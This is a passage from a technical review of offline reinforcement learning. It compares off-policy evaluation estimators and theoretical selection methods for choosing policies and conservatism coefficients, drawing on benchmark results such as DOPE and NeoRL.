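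Further training raised scores more than selection did. Training a random candidate further scored more than twice as high as picking the best one and leaving it unchanged. Active selection added another 18 points, but it was less effective on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and Ant, a four-legged one. Policies on those tasks often went a long time without improving, so the method could use up its budget before finding one that would improve. With 750,000 steps, active selection's overall score fell to 76.6.

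Even the smaller budget, a million steps, is far more than a few trials. It is as much new data as most of the logs contained, and on the running robots it amounts to at least 1,000 episodes. The candidates varied in algorithm, batch size and learning rate but kept the library's default conservatism coefficients, so the results don't show how well further training can correct a policy trained with a badly chosen coefficient.

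*Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the method, which used OPE to decide which candidates to train first. The estimates were often far from the true returns but tended to rank the policies in roughly the right order, so the method used only the ranking. The later version drops OPE because of its limited accuracy and starts by training every candidate for a round in the environment.

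## Tests of off-policy evaluation as a way to choose the coefficient

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) could in principle replace trials in the environment. A practitioner would train one policy for each candidate coefficient, estimate each policy's return from the logged data, and keep the policy with the highest estimate. This works only if the estimates are about equally reliable across the range of coefficients, but there is good reason to expect them to become less reliable as conservatism weakens.

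### The main estimators and their errors

Importance sampling gives each logged reward a weight. The weight reflects how much more likely the new policy π was than the behavior policy π_β to take the actions leading up to that reward. For n logged episodes, the estimate is

J_IS = (1/n) Σ γᵗ w_t r_t, summed over all episodes and steps

w_t = the product of π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) over steps 0 to t

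If the behavior policy's probabilities are known, this estimate is right on average. But the weights are products, so they can become enormous. With a ratio of 1.1 at every step, the weight after 100 steps is about 14,000, and with a ratio of 1.2 it is about 83 million. A few episodes then determine the estimate. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) cuts Hopper episodes from 1,000 steps to 30 to avoid extreme weights. A common variant, self-normalized importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

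Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a new critic for a finished policy:

1. Freeze the policy π and start a critic Q with random weights.
2. Draw a batch of logged transitions (s, a, r, s′).
3. For each one, compute the target y = r + γQ_old(s′, π(s′)), where Q_old is an earlier copy of the critic. If the episode ended there, use y = r.
4. Adjust the critic so that Q(s, a) moves toward y.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of updates, refreshing Q_old at regular intervals.
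6. Average the critic's values over the initial states in the log:

J_FQE = average of Q(s₀, π(s₀))

FQE trains a critic as in ordinary training but keeps the policy fixed. The policy therefore can't shift toward actions that the new critic overvalues, which removes one source of overestimation. But π(s′) may still be an action that isn't in the log, in which case the critic has to extrapolate, as in ordinary training. The resulting error is a bias, so averaging repeated FQE runs on the same log won't necessarily remove it.

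Many versions of FQE minimize a squared error, which makes them sensitive to rare, extreme rewards. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compares a squared-error estimator with one that learns the whole distribution of returns. In 400 simulated trials with very heavy-tailed rewards, the distributional method's estimates of the mean all fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while a notable share of the squared-error estimates did not.

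Doubly robust estimation starts from a critic's estimate and uses importance weights to correct it:

J_DR = (1/n) Σ γᵗ [ w_t ( r_t − Q(s_t, a_t) ) + w_{t−1} V(s_t) ]

Here V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the new policy's actions, and the weight before the first step is 1. The corrections average out to zero if the critic is accurate, and they cancel the critic's errors if the weights are accurate. But when the task is long and the policy is very different from the logged behavior, the critic is likely to be wrong and the weights extreme, so neither can compensate for the other.

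Density-ratio methods, of which the DICE family is the best known, avoid the product of weights. They learn a single ratio for each state-action pair:

J_DICE = 1/(1 − γ) × average over the log of ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

ρ(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_β(s, a)

where d_β is how often the pair occurs in the log and d_π is how often the new policy would visit it, with later visits discounted. Episode length no longer inflates the weights. But learning ρ usually means training one network to minimize an objective while another maximizes it, which can be difficult to get right. If the new policy visits pairs that never occur in the log, no weighting of logged rewards can account for them.

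Model rollouts use a simulator learned from the log. The evaluator runs the policy in it for M episodes and averages the predicted returns:

J_MB = (1/M) Σ γᵗ r̂(ŝ_t, a_t), summed over all simulated episodes and steps

Small errors in each predicted state accumulate, so a long rollout can end up in situations that the real environment would never produce.

These estimators differ in how much they can overestimate. Self-normalized importance sampling only averages logged rewards, so its estimate for each step can't exceed the best reward logged at that step, while FQE and model rollouts have no such limit.

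### Where fitted Q-evaluation worked

Paine and colleagues ran the most encouraging test. Their ten simulated tasks were four standard control problems, four robot-arm manipulation tasks, and two in which a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom must get through a corridor or past gaps. Camera images were some or all of the input to the arm and humanoid policies.

For each task they trained 256 policies: 64 with behavior cloning, 128 with CRR and 64 with D4PG. CRR stays fairly close to the logged data because it only imitates logged actions, while D4PG maximizes the critic. The three algorithms are in effect a coarse sweep of conservatism with three levels. All three used the same critic update, so the comparison isolates the effect of the policy update on how easy a policy is to evaluate.

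The policies trained with each algorithm differed in network width and depth, learning rate and training length. Paine and colleagues estimated each policy's return twice, first with the critic from its own training and then with a separate critic trained with FQE. They then ran the policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual return.

The training critics overestimated nearly every policy. The error was largest for D4PG, smaller for CRR and smallest for behavior cloning. FQE reduced the overestimates for every algorithm but left them in the same order. For behavior cloning and CRR, FQE's rank correlation with actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. On the humanoid tasks, where D4PG's own critics had given the worst policies the highest values, FQE still greatly overestimated D4PG. Rank correlation on these tasks was low for D4PG and for all three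 algorithms pooled.

Paine and colleagues also compared ways of turning a critic into a single number. The average value of the initial states worked best. The average value over all logged states was slightly worse, and the average TD error did poorly. They also tested a statistic that compares values in successful episodes with values in the whole log. It ranked policies less well than the initial-state value, even with the best of the several definitions of success they tried.

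They concluded that offline selection is feasible, even on hard tasks, if one uses an algorithm that stays near the data, re-evaluates its policies with FQE and ranks them by initial-state value. The evidence is strong under those conditions. The tasks included high-dimensional control from images, FQE used the same default settings on every task, and the policies it selected were usually much better than the median policy.

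The result is less reassuring for choosing a conservatism coefficient. The study's closest equivalent is CRR's β, which controls how strongly the algorithm prefers highly valued actions, and the study tested only two values, 0.1 and 10. The correlations are calculated across all 128 CRR policies, so they may largely reflect how well FQE detects networks that were too small or trained too briefly. The advice to stay near the data also assumes that someone has already chosen fairly strong conservatism.

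The logs were also favorable because they covered entire training runs of online learners, including failures and successes, and contained up to 16,000 episodes. Paine and colleagues left open how much data is needed to select hyperparameters and how the behavior policy affects the selection.

### Results on less favorable data

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021), known as DOPE, tested estimators under two sets of conditions. The first set used nine control tasks from RL Unplugged, whose logs cover the training of online learners. The candidate policies came from four offline algorithms trained on the same logs. The second set used D4RL, where many logs are narrower, and most candidates were snapshots of online learners that had never seen the log.

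The table gives medians across tasks, with regret normalized. The two regret columns aren't comparable because one allows five choices and the other allows only one.

| Estimator | RL Unplugged, rank correlation | RL Unplugged, regret@5 | D4RL, rank correlation | D4RL, regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| DICE | −0.11 | 0.44 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
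| FQE, squared error | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| FQE, distributional | 0.69 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Model rollouts, simpler model | 0.64 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Model rollouts, autoregressive model | 0.90 | 0.04 | – | – |

An autoregressive model, which predicts the next state one component at a time, ranked policies best overall, but its rank correlation on one robot-arm task was −0.33. Fu and colleagues noticed that when this model does badly, it gives all policies similar values, whereas distributional FQE, the other leading method, severely overestimates poor policies. The second failure is worse for selection, because similar values lead to a roughly random choice, while inflated values for poor policies lead to choosing one of them.

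On D4RL, the results depended heavily on the log. For the same HalfCheetah candidates, FQE's rank correlation was 0.78 with the expert log but −0.11 with the random log. A random policy tries every kind of action but rarely gets the robot running, so its log contains little about the states that good policies reach. On the three Hopper logs with rank correlations listed in the benchmark, FQE's were between −0.33 and −0.11. Each of these figures is uncertain by about 0.3, but none indicates a useful ranking on the robot with the strictest conservatism requirements in the sweeps. For one large maze and one robotic-hand task, FQE's regret@1 was 1.00, meaning its first choice was essentially always the worst candidate.

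Voloshin, Le and colleagues, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, directly varied the distance between the two policies. They compared 33 estimators in eight environments with a finite set of actions. No estimator was consistently best. The most successful, a hybrid of FQE and importance weighting, came within 10 percent of the best result in 30 percent of conditions, compared with 23.7 percent for plain FQE.

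One of their experiments is especially relevant to conservatism. They measured mismatch as the largest ratio π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) over all states and actions, raised to the power of the episode length. Increasing this measure by lengthening episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while increasing it by the same amount with more divergent policies made them about 100 times less accurate. Changing a conservatism coefficient changes the divergence but not the episode length.

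In Enduro, an Atari driving game with episodes of 1,000 steps, FQE and the other direct methods did not convincingly beat a simple average of the logged data. That average is the same for every candidate, so it can't be used to rank them. Model rollouts were among the weakest direct methods overall, although they did well in DOPE. The inputs may explain part of this difference, since DOPE's models received joint positions and speeds, while some of Voloshin and colleagues' environments supplied images.

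DOPE leaves some doubt about why D4RL was harder than RL Unplugged, since the two halves differ in both the logs and the source of the candidates. Someone tuning a coefficient trains the candidates on the log, as in the RL Unplugged half. If the D4RL correlations were low because of the source of the candidates, they would understate how well off-policy evaluation works for this use.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) give a reason to doubt that in *NeoRL*. Their candidates also came from offline training, but the logs imitated those of a cautious operator. On Walker2d, they ran policies that earned roughly 25, 50 or 75 percent of an expert's return, added noise to some actions, and recorded logs of 99, 999 and 9,999 episodes at each level. For each log, they saved hundreds of policies trained with seven algorithms and ranked them with FQE. The scores below are averages over the nine logs for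 policies from the second half of training, where 0 is the worst candidate and 1 is the best.

| How the policy was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| One policy at random | 0.430 |
| FQE's first choice | 0.091 |
| Best of FQE's top three | 0.262 |
| Best of FQE's top five | 0.334 |

FQE's first choice scored below the random average on all nine logs. Running its top five policies and keeping the best would still have done worse on average than drawing one at random. The average rank correlation was −0.005, so FQE's ranking carried almost no information across the whole set, but it was misleading at the top.

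Larger logs did not help FQE choose better policies. Its first choice averaged 0.24 with 99 episodes, 0.017 with 999 and 0.015 with 9,999, though results with the smallest logs varied widely between runs. The 2022 version of *NeoRL* kept the conclusion that current methods "could hardly select the best policy".

The mix of candidates probably contributed to this result. It included a model-based algorithm with no penalty for leaving the data. That algorithm's best settings returned between −25 and 1,047 on these logs, compared with about 2,000 to 4,000 for CQL. Paine and colleagues had also found that FQE ranked policies poorly when the candidates included an unconstrained algorithm. Restricting the candidates to conservative algorithms might therefore have improved the result considerably.

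Newer tests mostly use the same kinds of candidates. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which evaluates policies by generating trajectories with a diffusion model, uses ten policies per D4RL task, trained to different levels of ability. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* uses DOPE's policies on 15 datasets. A set of candidates that ranges from novice to expert tests whether an estimator can recognize skill, which is different from, and probably easier than, ranking candidates that differ only in their conservatism coefficient.

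### Why the highest estimate favors weak conservatism

Lowering the coefficient lets the policy take actions that are rarer in the log. The evaluator has less data on those actions, so its estimate becomes less certain. Most other hyperparameters aren't tied to the estimate's uncertainty in this way. For example, two policies trained with different network widths may well stay equally close to the log, and then their estimates have errors of similar size.

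Choosing the highest estimate rewards large errors. Suppose a medium coefficient gives a policy with a true return of 80, and the evaluator's error for it has a standard deviation of 10. A weak coefficient gives a policy with a true return of 20 and an error deviation of 60. If both errors are normal, independent and centered on zero, the difference between the two estimates has a mean of 60 in favor of the medium setting and a standard deviation of

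√(10² + 60²) ≈ 60.8

The weak setting has the higher estimate whenever the difference between the two estimates falls more than about one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 16 percent of the time. The evaluator is unbiased in this case, so the weak setting ranks higher only because its estimate is so variable.

The estimate for a weak setting is also likely to be biased upward. Training moved the policy toward actions that one critic overrated, and a second critic trained on the same log may overrate some of the same actions. If the bias is 40 points, the average gap between the estimates shrinks to 20 and the weak setting gets the higher estimate 37 percent of the time. The expected loss from choosing by estimate is then about 22 points.

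A search usually includes several weak settings, and only one of them has to get lucky:

| Candidates | Chance that a weak setting is chosen |
|---|---|
| One medium, one weak, both with error deviation 10 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| One medium, one weak, deviations 10 and 60 | 16% |
| The same, with the weak estimate biased upward by 40 | 37% |
| One medium, four weak, no bias | 50% |
| One medium, four weak, each biased upward by 40 | 83% |

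The example assumes independent errors, which makes it somewhat too pessimistic, because all the estimates come from the same log and may err in the same direction. But shared errors cancel only when they are similar in size. If the two errors in the second row always moved together, with the weak setting's error six times the other's, the weak setting would still be chosen 12 percent of the time.

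The mistakes also tend to favor too little conservatism, which the sweeps showed can hurt performance far more than too much. A very conservative policy stays where the log has plenty of data, so its estimate is fairly accurate and it seldom ranks first by chance. A weakly conservative policy does so more often.

Paine and colleagues found that cloning was easiest to evaluate, CRR next and D4PG hardest, which fits this account. The large effect of policy divergence in the experiments by Voloshin and colleagues fits it too. Both studies support the mechanism, but neither varied a single coefficient over a fine grid, so they don't show how often it would spoil an ordinary search.

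### When several candidates can be tested

If a practitioner can try a few policies online, OPE only needs to produce a shortlist. But regret@k, like expected online performance, doesn't measure the damage that policies other than the best one on the list may do when the practitioner tries them.

Kiyohara and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure from finance, the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's gain by its volatility. Their version for a shortlist of k policies is

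SharpeRatio@k = (best@k − J(π_β)) / std@k

where best@k is the highest actual return on the list, J(π_β) is the behavior policy's return and std@k is the standard deviation of the actual returns on the list.

Suppose the behavior policy returns 50. One estimator's top three policies return 80, 75 and 70, and another's return 80, 75 and 10. Both lists contain the same best policy, so they have the same regret@3. The SharpeRatio@3 is about 7.3 for the first list and 0.9 for the second, because the metric penalizes the risk of running the policy that returns 10.

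In 70 trials (seven tasks with ten random seeds each), the best estimator under the new measure differed from the best under rank correlation in 36 trials, under mean squared error in 42 and under regret@1 in 59. On Hopper, FQE came last because it tended to overestimate poor policies, and a density-ratio method (DICE) came first, although DICE had been one of the weakest methods in DOPE. Doubly robust methods did not consistently beat the simpler ones.

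SharpeRatio@k can also give a higher score to a list of uniformly mediocre policies than to a list of better ones. With the same behavior policy, a list of policies with returns of 60, 60 and 59 scores about 21, three times the score of the list with returns of 80, 75 and 70. The measure is most useful when read alongside best@k.

The candidates in these tests were CQL policies and either IQL or BCQ policies, with three networks for each algorithm and four levels of added noise. Noise makes a policy differ from the logged data at random, whereas weak conservatism makes it differ where the critic's estimated returns are high. The tests may therefore understate how many bad policies would reach the shortlist in a search over coefficients. Kiyohara and colleagues recommend testing at least four policies, because results with three or fewer fluctuated a lot.

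Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared methods for making the shortlist. The best method depended on the number of trials, and with few trials a random choice could be competitive. Choosing the policies whose actions differed least from the logged ones did reasonably well across tasks, log sizes and levels of behavior policy. This simple method doesn't estimate returns, so inflated values can't affect the choice, but it would also rule out a coefficient that rightly lets the policy depart further from the log.

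### Who tunes the evaluator?

To use FQE, a practitioner has to choose a network size, a learning rate, a loss function and a number of updates. Someone who turns to FQE to avoid tuning another algorithm by trial therefore has to tune FQE instead, with the same shortage of feedback. Voloshin and colleagues note in a footnote that tuning OPE isn't practical because there is no validation signal. Bellman error can't serve as one, for the same reasons that it is a poor guide to the original policies.

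DOPE shows that these choices can decide the outcome. Its two versions of FQE have almost identical median rank correlations on the RL Unplugged tasks, 0.70 and 0.69. On individual tasks they often disagree:

| Task | FQE, squared error | FQE, distributional |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| Fish swimming | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Turning an object with a finger | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Walker standing | 0.96 | 0.87 |

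On the humanoid task, regret@5 was 0.99 with one version and 0.24 with the other. The versions come from different codebases and differ in more than the loss, so the table doesn't show which difference caused the gap. A practitioner with only logged data would have two rankings of the same policies and no way to tell which to believe.

Some evaluators have relied on true policy returns, the information they are meant to replace. Fu and colleagues tuned one method, the variational power method, against true policy values on a simple cart-and-pole task and then kept those settings for the other tasks. Its rank correlation was 0.01 even on the task used for tuning. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* trains a model to rank policies from examples whose returns are already known. For each simulated robot, it used 30 policies for training and 10 for validation, and measured each policy's return over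 100 episodes in the real environment. These known returns allow proper validation, but only for someone who has already run dozens of policies, as a company with years of past controllers might have.

In practice the regress may stop early, because an evaluator doesn't need perfect settings if many settings work. Paine and colleagues obtained their high correlations with FQE settings taken unchanged from an existing CRR implementation. On the four control problems, they varied the number of updates and found little effect, except that FQE eventually diverged on one task for policies trained with D4PG, again the unconstrained algorithm. They did not test the other settings thoroughly, and they describe tuning FQE as an open problem.

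### Ranking as an easier task than estimation

Defenders of OPE can reply that selection doesn't require accurate returns, since an estimator that is too high by 1,000 for every policy still ranks them correctly. Paine et al. and Qin et al. both make this point, and the DOPE results give it some support. On D4RL, importance sampling had the largest median error (604, compared with 398 for FQE) but the lowest median regret@1. FQE had the lowest average regret@1.

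The reply helps only to the extent that the candidates share the same error. In the earlier example, adding 1,000 to both estimates leaves the weak setting's chance of winning at 16 percent, while adding 40 to its estimate alone raises the chance to 37 percent. The coefficient tends to produce this second, unequal kind of error. Candidates that all stay close to the logged data are more likely to have similar errors, which may be why FQE ranked the cloning and CRR policies so well.

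A good overall ranking also isn't enough if the policy ranked first is a poor one. On NeoRL's largest log of low-quality Walker2d behavior, FQE had a rank correlation of 0.34, its best result on the nine logs. The policy it ranked first scored 0.009, while one picked at random would have averaged 0.427.

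## What theory proves about choosing a policy from logged data

FQE may rank policies poorly because of flaws that a better method would fix, or because the log contains too little information for any method to rank them well. Lower bounds help distinguish these explanations because they apply to every method of using the data.

### Selection can be as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that selecting the best policy is, in the worst case, no easier than estimating returns. They call a selection method sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it picks a policy whose return is within ε of the best candidate's. An evaluation method is sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it estimates a policy's return to within ε.

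Accurate value estimates are enough to select a good policy. If every candidate's estimated value is within ε/2 of its true value, the policy with the highest estimate has a true value within ε of the best candidate's. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so trying twenty coefficients instead of five requires little additional data.

To prove the converse, Liu and colleagues turn a selection method into an evaluation method. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 100 and we want to know the return of a policy π:

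1. Add an imaginary first state with two actions. One ends the episode with a known reward r, and the other starts the original task.
2. Create two candidates. One takes the reward r, and the other starts the task and follows π.
3. Set r = 50 and run the selection method on the log, adding invented transitions for the new state. These cost nothing, because we chose what happens there.
4. If the method picks the candidate that follows π, raise r to 75. If it picks the known reward, lower r to 25.
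5. Continue halving the interval.

After seven rounds, the interval is less than 1 wide. If each choice was correct to within ε = 1, the interval's midpoint is within 1.5 of π's true return. Every round uses the same log, so if a selection method always needed much less data than evaluation, we could use it to evaluate policies with much less data too.

A particular problem can still be easier than the worst case. If all candidate policies have the same return, any choice is correct, even if that return is hard to estimate.

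The two candidates in the proof resemble a real choice between coefficients. A very conservative policy acts much like the behavior policy, so its return is close to the logged average and corresponds to the known value r. A less conservative policy has an unknown return, and the practitioner has to decide whether it is higher.

Liu and colleagues also show how much data the worst case requires. In their example, an agent must take the right action at each of H steps to reach a final state, which is the only one with a reward. The right action is always the one that the behavior policy takes least often, and any other leads to a dead end. With A actions per step, even a uniformly random behavior policy finishes the sequence only once in A^H episodes. A sound selection method needs at least on the order of

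A^(H−1) / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. With four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 26 million.

Choosing a policy with less data requires further assumptions, and the usual one is coverage. Coverage means that, for some constant C, no candidate visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as the pair appears in the log. In the example, C is at least A^H. When C is small and the critic's network can represent the values it has to learn, FQE needs only a moderate amount of data.

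### Bellman error and the double-sampling problem

Selecting by Bellman error avoids estimating returns. This approach takes the critics that training produced and measures how well each one satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Only the optimal critic, Q\*, satisfies this equation everywhere, and the policy that takes its highest-valued actions is optimal.

Besides the problems of missing data and canceling errors described earlier, Bellman error is hard to measure when outcomes are random. Suppose that a first state leads with equal probability to a losing state, which pays 0, or a winning state, which pays 10. There is no discounting, and each episode ends after the payment. One critic is correct, and the other pulls the two later values toward the middle:

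| | Correct critic | Compressed critic |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the losing state | 0 | 2.5 |
| Value of the winning state | 10 | 7.5 |
| Squared TD error, first step | 25 | 6.25 |
| Squared TD error, second step | 0 | 6.25 |
| Average squared TD error | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Average squared Bellman error | 0 | 3.125 |

The compressed critic has half the TD error, although only the correct critic satisfies the Bellman equation. More episodes would not change the result. The reason is that squaring a TD error also counts the randomness of the next state:

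average squared TD error = average squared Bellman error + average variance of r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The variance term depends on the critic, so a critic can lower its TD error by predicting similar values for every possible next state.

Two independent outcomes from the same state and action would solve the problem, which is why it is called the double-sampling problem. The correct critic's TD error in the first state is +5 or −5 with equal probability, so the product of two independent errors averages zero. A simulator can return to the same state and sample again, but a log of continuous states rarely contains a second outcome from the same state and action. The problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, where the variance is zero.

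Liu and colleagues' method, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), trains a separate network to predict each critic's TD error from the state and action. The network can't predict the random part of that error, so its output estimates the Bellman error. This is ordinary regression with fixed targets, so a practitioner can choose the network's size by its loss on held-out data, whereas FQE has no comparable check.

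For the selected policy to be good, the log must cover an optimal policy as well as all the candidates. At least one candidate's critic must also have a mean squared Bellman error no greater than some small ε_sub. The selected policy's return is then within

2H √( C(ε_sub + ε_est) )

of the best candidate's, where ε_est is the error in estimating Bellman error. More data reduces ε_est but not ε_sub. With ten steps, rewards of at most 1, C = 4 and ε_sub = 0.01, the bound is 4 even with unlimited data, when no policy can return more than 10.

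The requirement on the critics excludes some good policies. A critic equal to 100Q\* gives an optimal policy, because multiplying by 100 doesn't change the order of actions. But that critic has a large Bellman error, and the method would rank it below a critic equal to Q\* plus some noise, even if the noise made the policy worse.

Liu and colleagues tested IBES on two small control tasks, Acrobot and CartPole, and on random versions of both. The candidates were CQL policies trained with different coefficients, learning rates, network sizes and training lengths. IBES needed less data than other methods based on Bellman error. It often did better than FQE when samples were small or when the log included near-optimal behavior. FQE did very well when the log covered all the candidates, and its failures often came from greatly overestimating one policy. Using FQE to shortlist ten policies and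 IBES to choose among them worked more consistently than either method alone.

### The batch value-function tournament

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, proposed a way around double sampling that requires no extra network. Their batch value-function tournament (BVFT) groups logged transitions by the values that the candidate critics give them. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a practical method. To score a critic Q₁, it takes these steps:

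1. Pair Q₁ with another candidate, Q₂, and round the outputs of both to a chosen resolution.
2. Put two logged state-action pairs in the same group if Q₁ gives them the same rounded value and Q₂ does too.
3. Within each group, average the targets r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′).
4. Measure the root-mean-square difference between Q₁'s values and the averages of their groups.
5. Repeat with every other candidate in place of Q₂, and use the largest difference as Q₁'s score.

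The method selects the critic with the lowest score. Averaging within groups removes the randomness in the targets that caused the problem with TD error. In the example above, the correct critic's targets in the first state average 5, which equals its value there, so its score is zero. The compressed critic is off by 2.5 in both later states and scores about 1.8.

The pairing matters because a bad grouping could hide an error by averaging transitions whose true values differ. If one of the candidates is Q\*, pairing Q₁ with it keeps those transitions in separate groups, so any error in Q₁ shows up. The tournament scores each critic by its worst pairing, so nobody has to know in advance which candidate is Q\*. If Q\* is among the candidates and unlimited data covers every state and action, only Q\* scores zero.

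The resolution would be another hyperparameter, but Zhang and Jiang found a way to set it from the logged data. If it is too fine, each transition has its own group, and the score becomes the biased TD error. If it is too coarse, rounding errors dominate. The score is usually lowest in between, so they try several resolutions and keep the one with the lowest score. This worked almost as well as using the true returns to pick the best fixed resolution.

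In tests on five Atari games, with BCQ policies that differed in network design, learning rate and training length, BVFT selected about as well with 50,000 transitions as FQE did with a million. BVFT also beat squared TD error by a wide margin on most tasks, including CartPole and Pendulum, where outcomes are deterministic and TD error has no double-sampling bias. Removing that bias therefore doesn't make Bellman error a good guide to the best policy.

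Choosing the critic with the highest average value worked as well as BVFT on some tasks but failed badly on others, such as the Atari game Seaquest. Atari tests with CQL candidates gave similar results.

BVFT performed less well for Liu and colleagues, who used a modified version of Zhang and Jiang's code. In their control tasks, it did about as well as squared TD error, perhaps because its resolution was so fine that the two scores were nearly the same.

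On three simulated robots with continuous actions, neither BVFT nor any other method that relied only on the training critics consistently beat a random ranking. Zhang and Jiang observed that the policy often stopped changing long before its critic became accurate, so there was no good critic among the candidates to select.

They first changed the target to r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), so that the tournament checks whether a critic is accurate for its own policy. A bad policy with an accurate critic then gets a perfect score, so they also subtracted a multiple of the critic's average value. This still didn't help, because the critics were poor. Replacing them with critics from FQE worked well, but so did ranking policies by FQE alone.

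The tournament was more useful for tuning FQE. Zhang and Jiang ran several versions of FQE on each policy, used the tournament to choose the most accurate critic for that policy, and ranked the policies by the chosen critics' values. The results were about as good as those from the best single version of FQE, or better. This is one way to tune FQE, a problem Paine and colleagues had left open. But FQE still used a million transitions, so the data savings seen on Atari disappeared.

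Zhang and Jiang also prove a bound on the error of the chosen critic, but it can be very loose. The bound multiplies the error of the best available critic by (2 + 4√C)/(1 − γ), where this C comes from a stricter coverage condition than the one above. At C = 4 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 1,000.

### Oracle inequalities for choosing a model class

An oracle inequality guarantees that a method does nearly as well as someone who knew the best option in advance. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) proves one for choosing how complex a critic should be. The candidates are nested classes of functions, such as linear models with increasing numbers of features.

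The ModBE algorithm trains a critic from the smallest function class and uses it to compute Bellman targets. It then fits a function from a larger class to the same targets. If the larger class predicts held-out targets better by more than a set tolerance, ModBE moves up one class and starts again. Since both classes predict the same targets, their random part adds equally to both losses and cancels in the comparison.

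The guarantee requires a complete class, meaning that applying the Bellman backup to any function in the class gives another function in the class. If n is the number of logged transitions per step and F is the smallest complete class, the learned policy's return falls short of the optimum by at most about

√( C H³ log|F| / n )

ModBE and a simpler hold-out comparison both matched the best class in a one-step decision problem and in CartPole. Neither reliably found the best class in MountainCar, though ModBE did better.

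ModBE can't choose a conservatism coefficient, because policies trained with different values of α normally use the same class of critics. It also assumes that the log covers everything any policy could do, whereas some pessimistic algorithms need it to cover only one good policy.

An earlier result explains why Lee and colleagues did not relax this assumption. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, studied one-step decisions with linear models. Their learner is conservative: it subtracts β times an uncertainty measure from each estimated reward. For a single model with d features and n logged decisions, its loss relative to any chosen policy is at most

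approximation error + 2β × the average uncertainty of that policy's actions

The theory gives an explicit formula for β, which shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for d features and n logged decisions. With 10 features, 10,000 decisions, a regularization weight of 1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, β is about 0.15. Unlike the condition on CQL's α, the formula uses only quantities the practitioner knows. But it accounts only for random noise, so if the features can't represent the true rewards, β doesn't cover the resulting error.

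Choosing among several feature sets means balancing approximation error, complexity and coverage. Lee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can balance all three as well as someone who knew the best set in advance. An algorithm can nearly match that person on any two of them if the third is ignored. Supervised learning avoids this problem because coverage is not an issue there.

### Guarantees for choosing an evaluator

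Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, tunes FQE using shared targets. For each candidate setting, the method computes the gap at every backup between that setting's held-out loss and the lowest loss any candidate achieves on the same targets. It then sums the square roots of these gaps and chooses the setting with the smallest total.

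This version has no hyperparameters of its own. Its error bound depends on the best setting's error in approximating a true Bellman backup, multiplied by a measure of how far the evaluated policy departs from the log. The log must include every kind of situation this policy can reach. A second version uses a kernel function to measure similarity between state-action pairs. It tolerates poor candidates better, but the user must choose the kernel.

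The only test used a simulated inventory problem with 480 transitions from a random policy. The settings differed in how many decision trees, from 1 to 128, they used to fit the values. The version without hyperparameters beat most of the kernel versions, especially when episodes were long or the evaluated policy was far from random.

*Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Miyaguchi, 2026) improves on the earlier error rate. Its estimator multiplies a critic's TD error by a test function f(s, a) and averages the product over the log. The TD error is not squared, so its random part averages out. The score is the largest value any f gives when this average is divided by the size of f. The divisor is kept to at least 1 so that a very small f can't make the score unstable. Finding the best f is a standard learning problem, so its hyperparameters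 can be chosen on held-out data too.

Miyaguchi proves that the chosen critic's error in estimating the policy's return is at most a multiple of the smallest Bellman error among the candidates, plus the estimator's own error. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the method tracked the best candidate as the log grew. That test is a proof of concept and gives little evidence of how the method would perform on tasks with robots or images.

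*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026), the most recent method, uses the differences between candidate critics as test functions, so it doesn't need to search for one. If Q₂ is correct, then Q₁ − Q₂ is Q₁'s error, and multiplying it by Q₁'s TD error shows how large that error is. In the coin-flip example, the average product is 3.125 for the compressed critic and 0 for the correct one.

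The method scores each critic by its worst comparison, after subtracting a penalty that limits the influence of very bad comparators. Its guarantee doesn't weaken when candidates are nearly identical, an advantage over LSTD-Tournament, an earlier method that uses the candidates as test functions.

The guarantee does require that the average product not vanish when a critic is wrong. This holds automatically if the evaluated policy produced the log, but it may fail otherwise. A second version removes the requirement by weighting transitions according to how often the evaluated policy would visit them, though the weights must then be estimated. The table gives the average error in a policy's estimated value after each method has chosen a critic:

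| Method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | Four robots, D4RL logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
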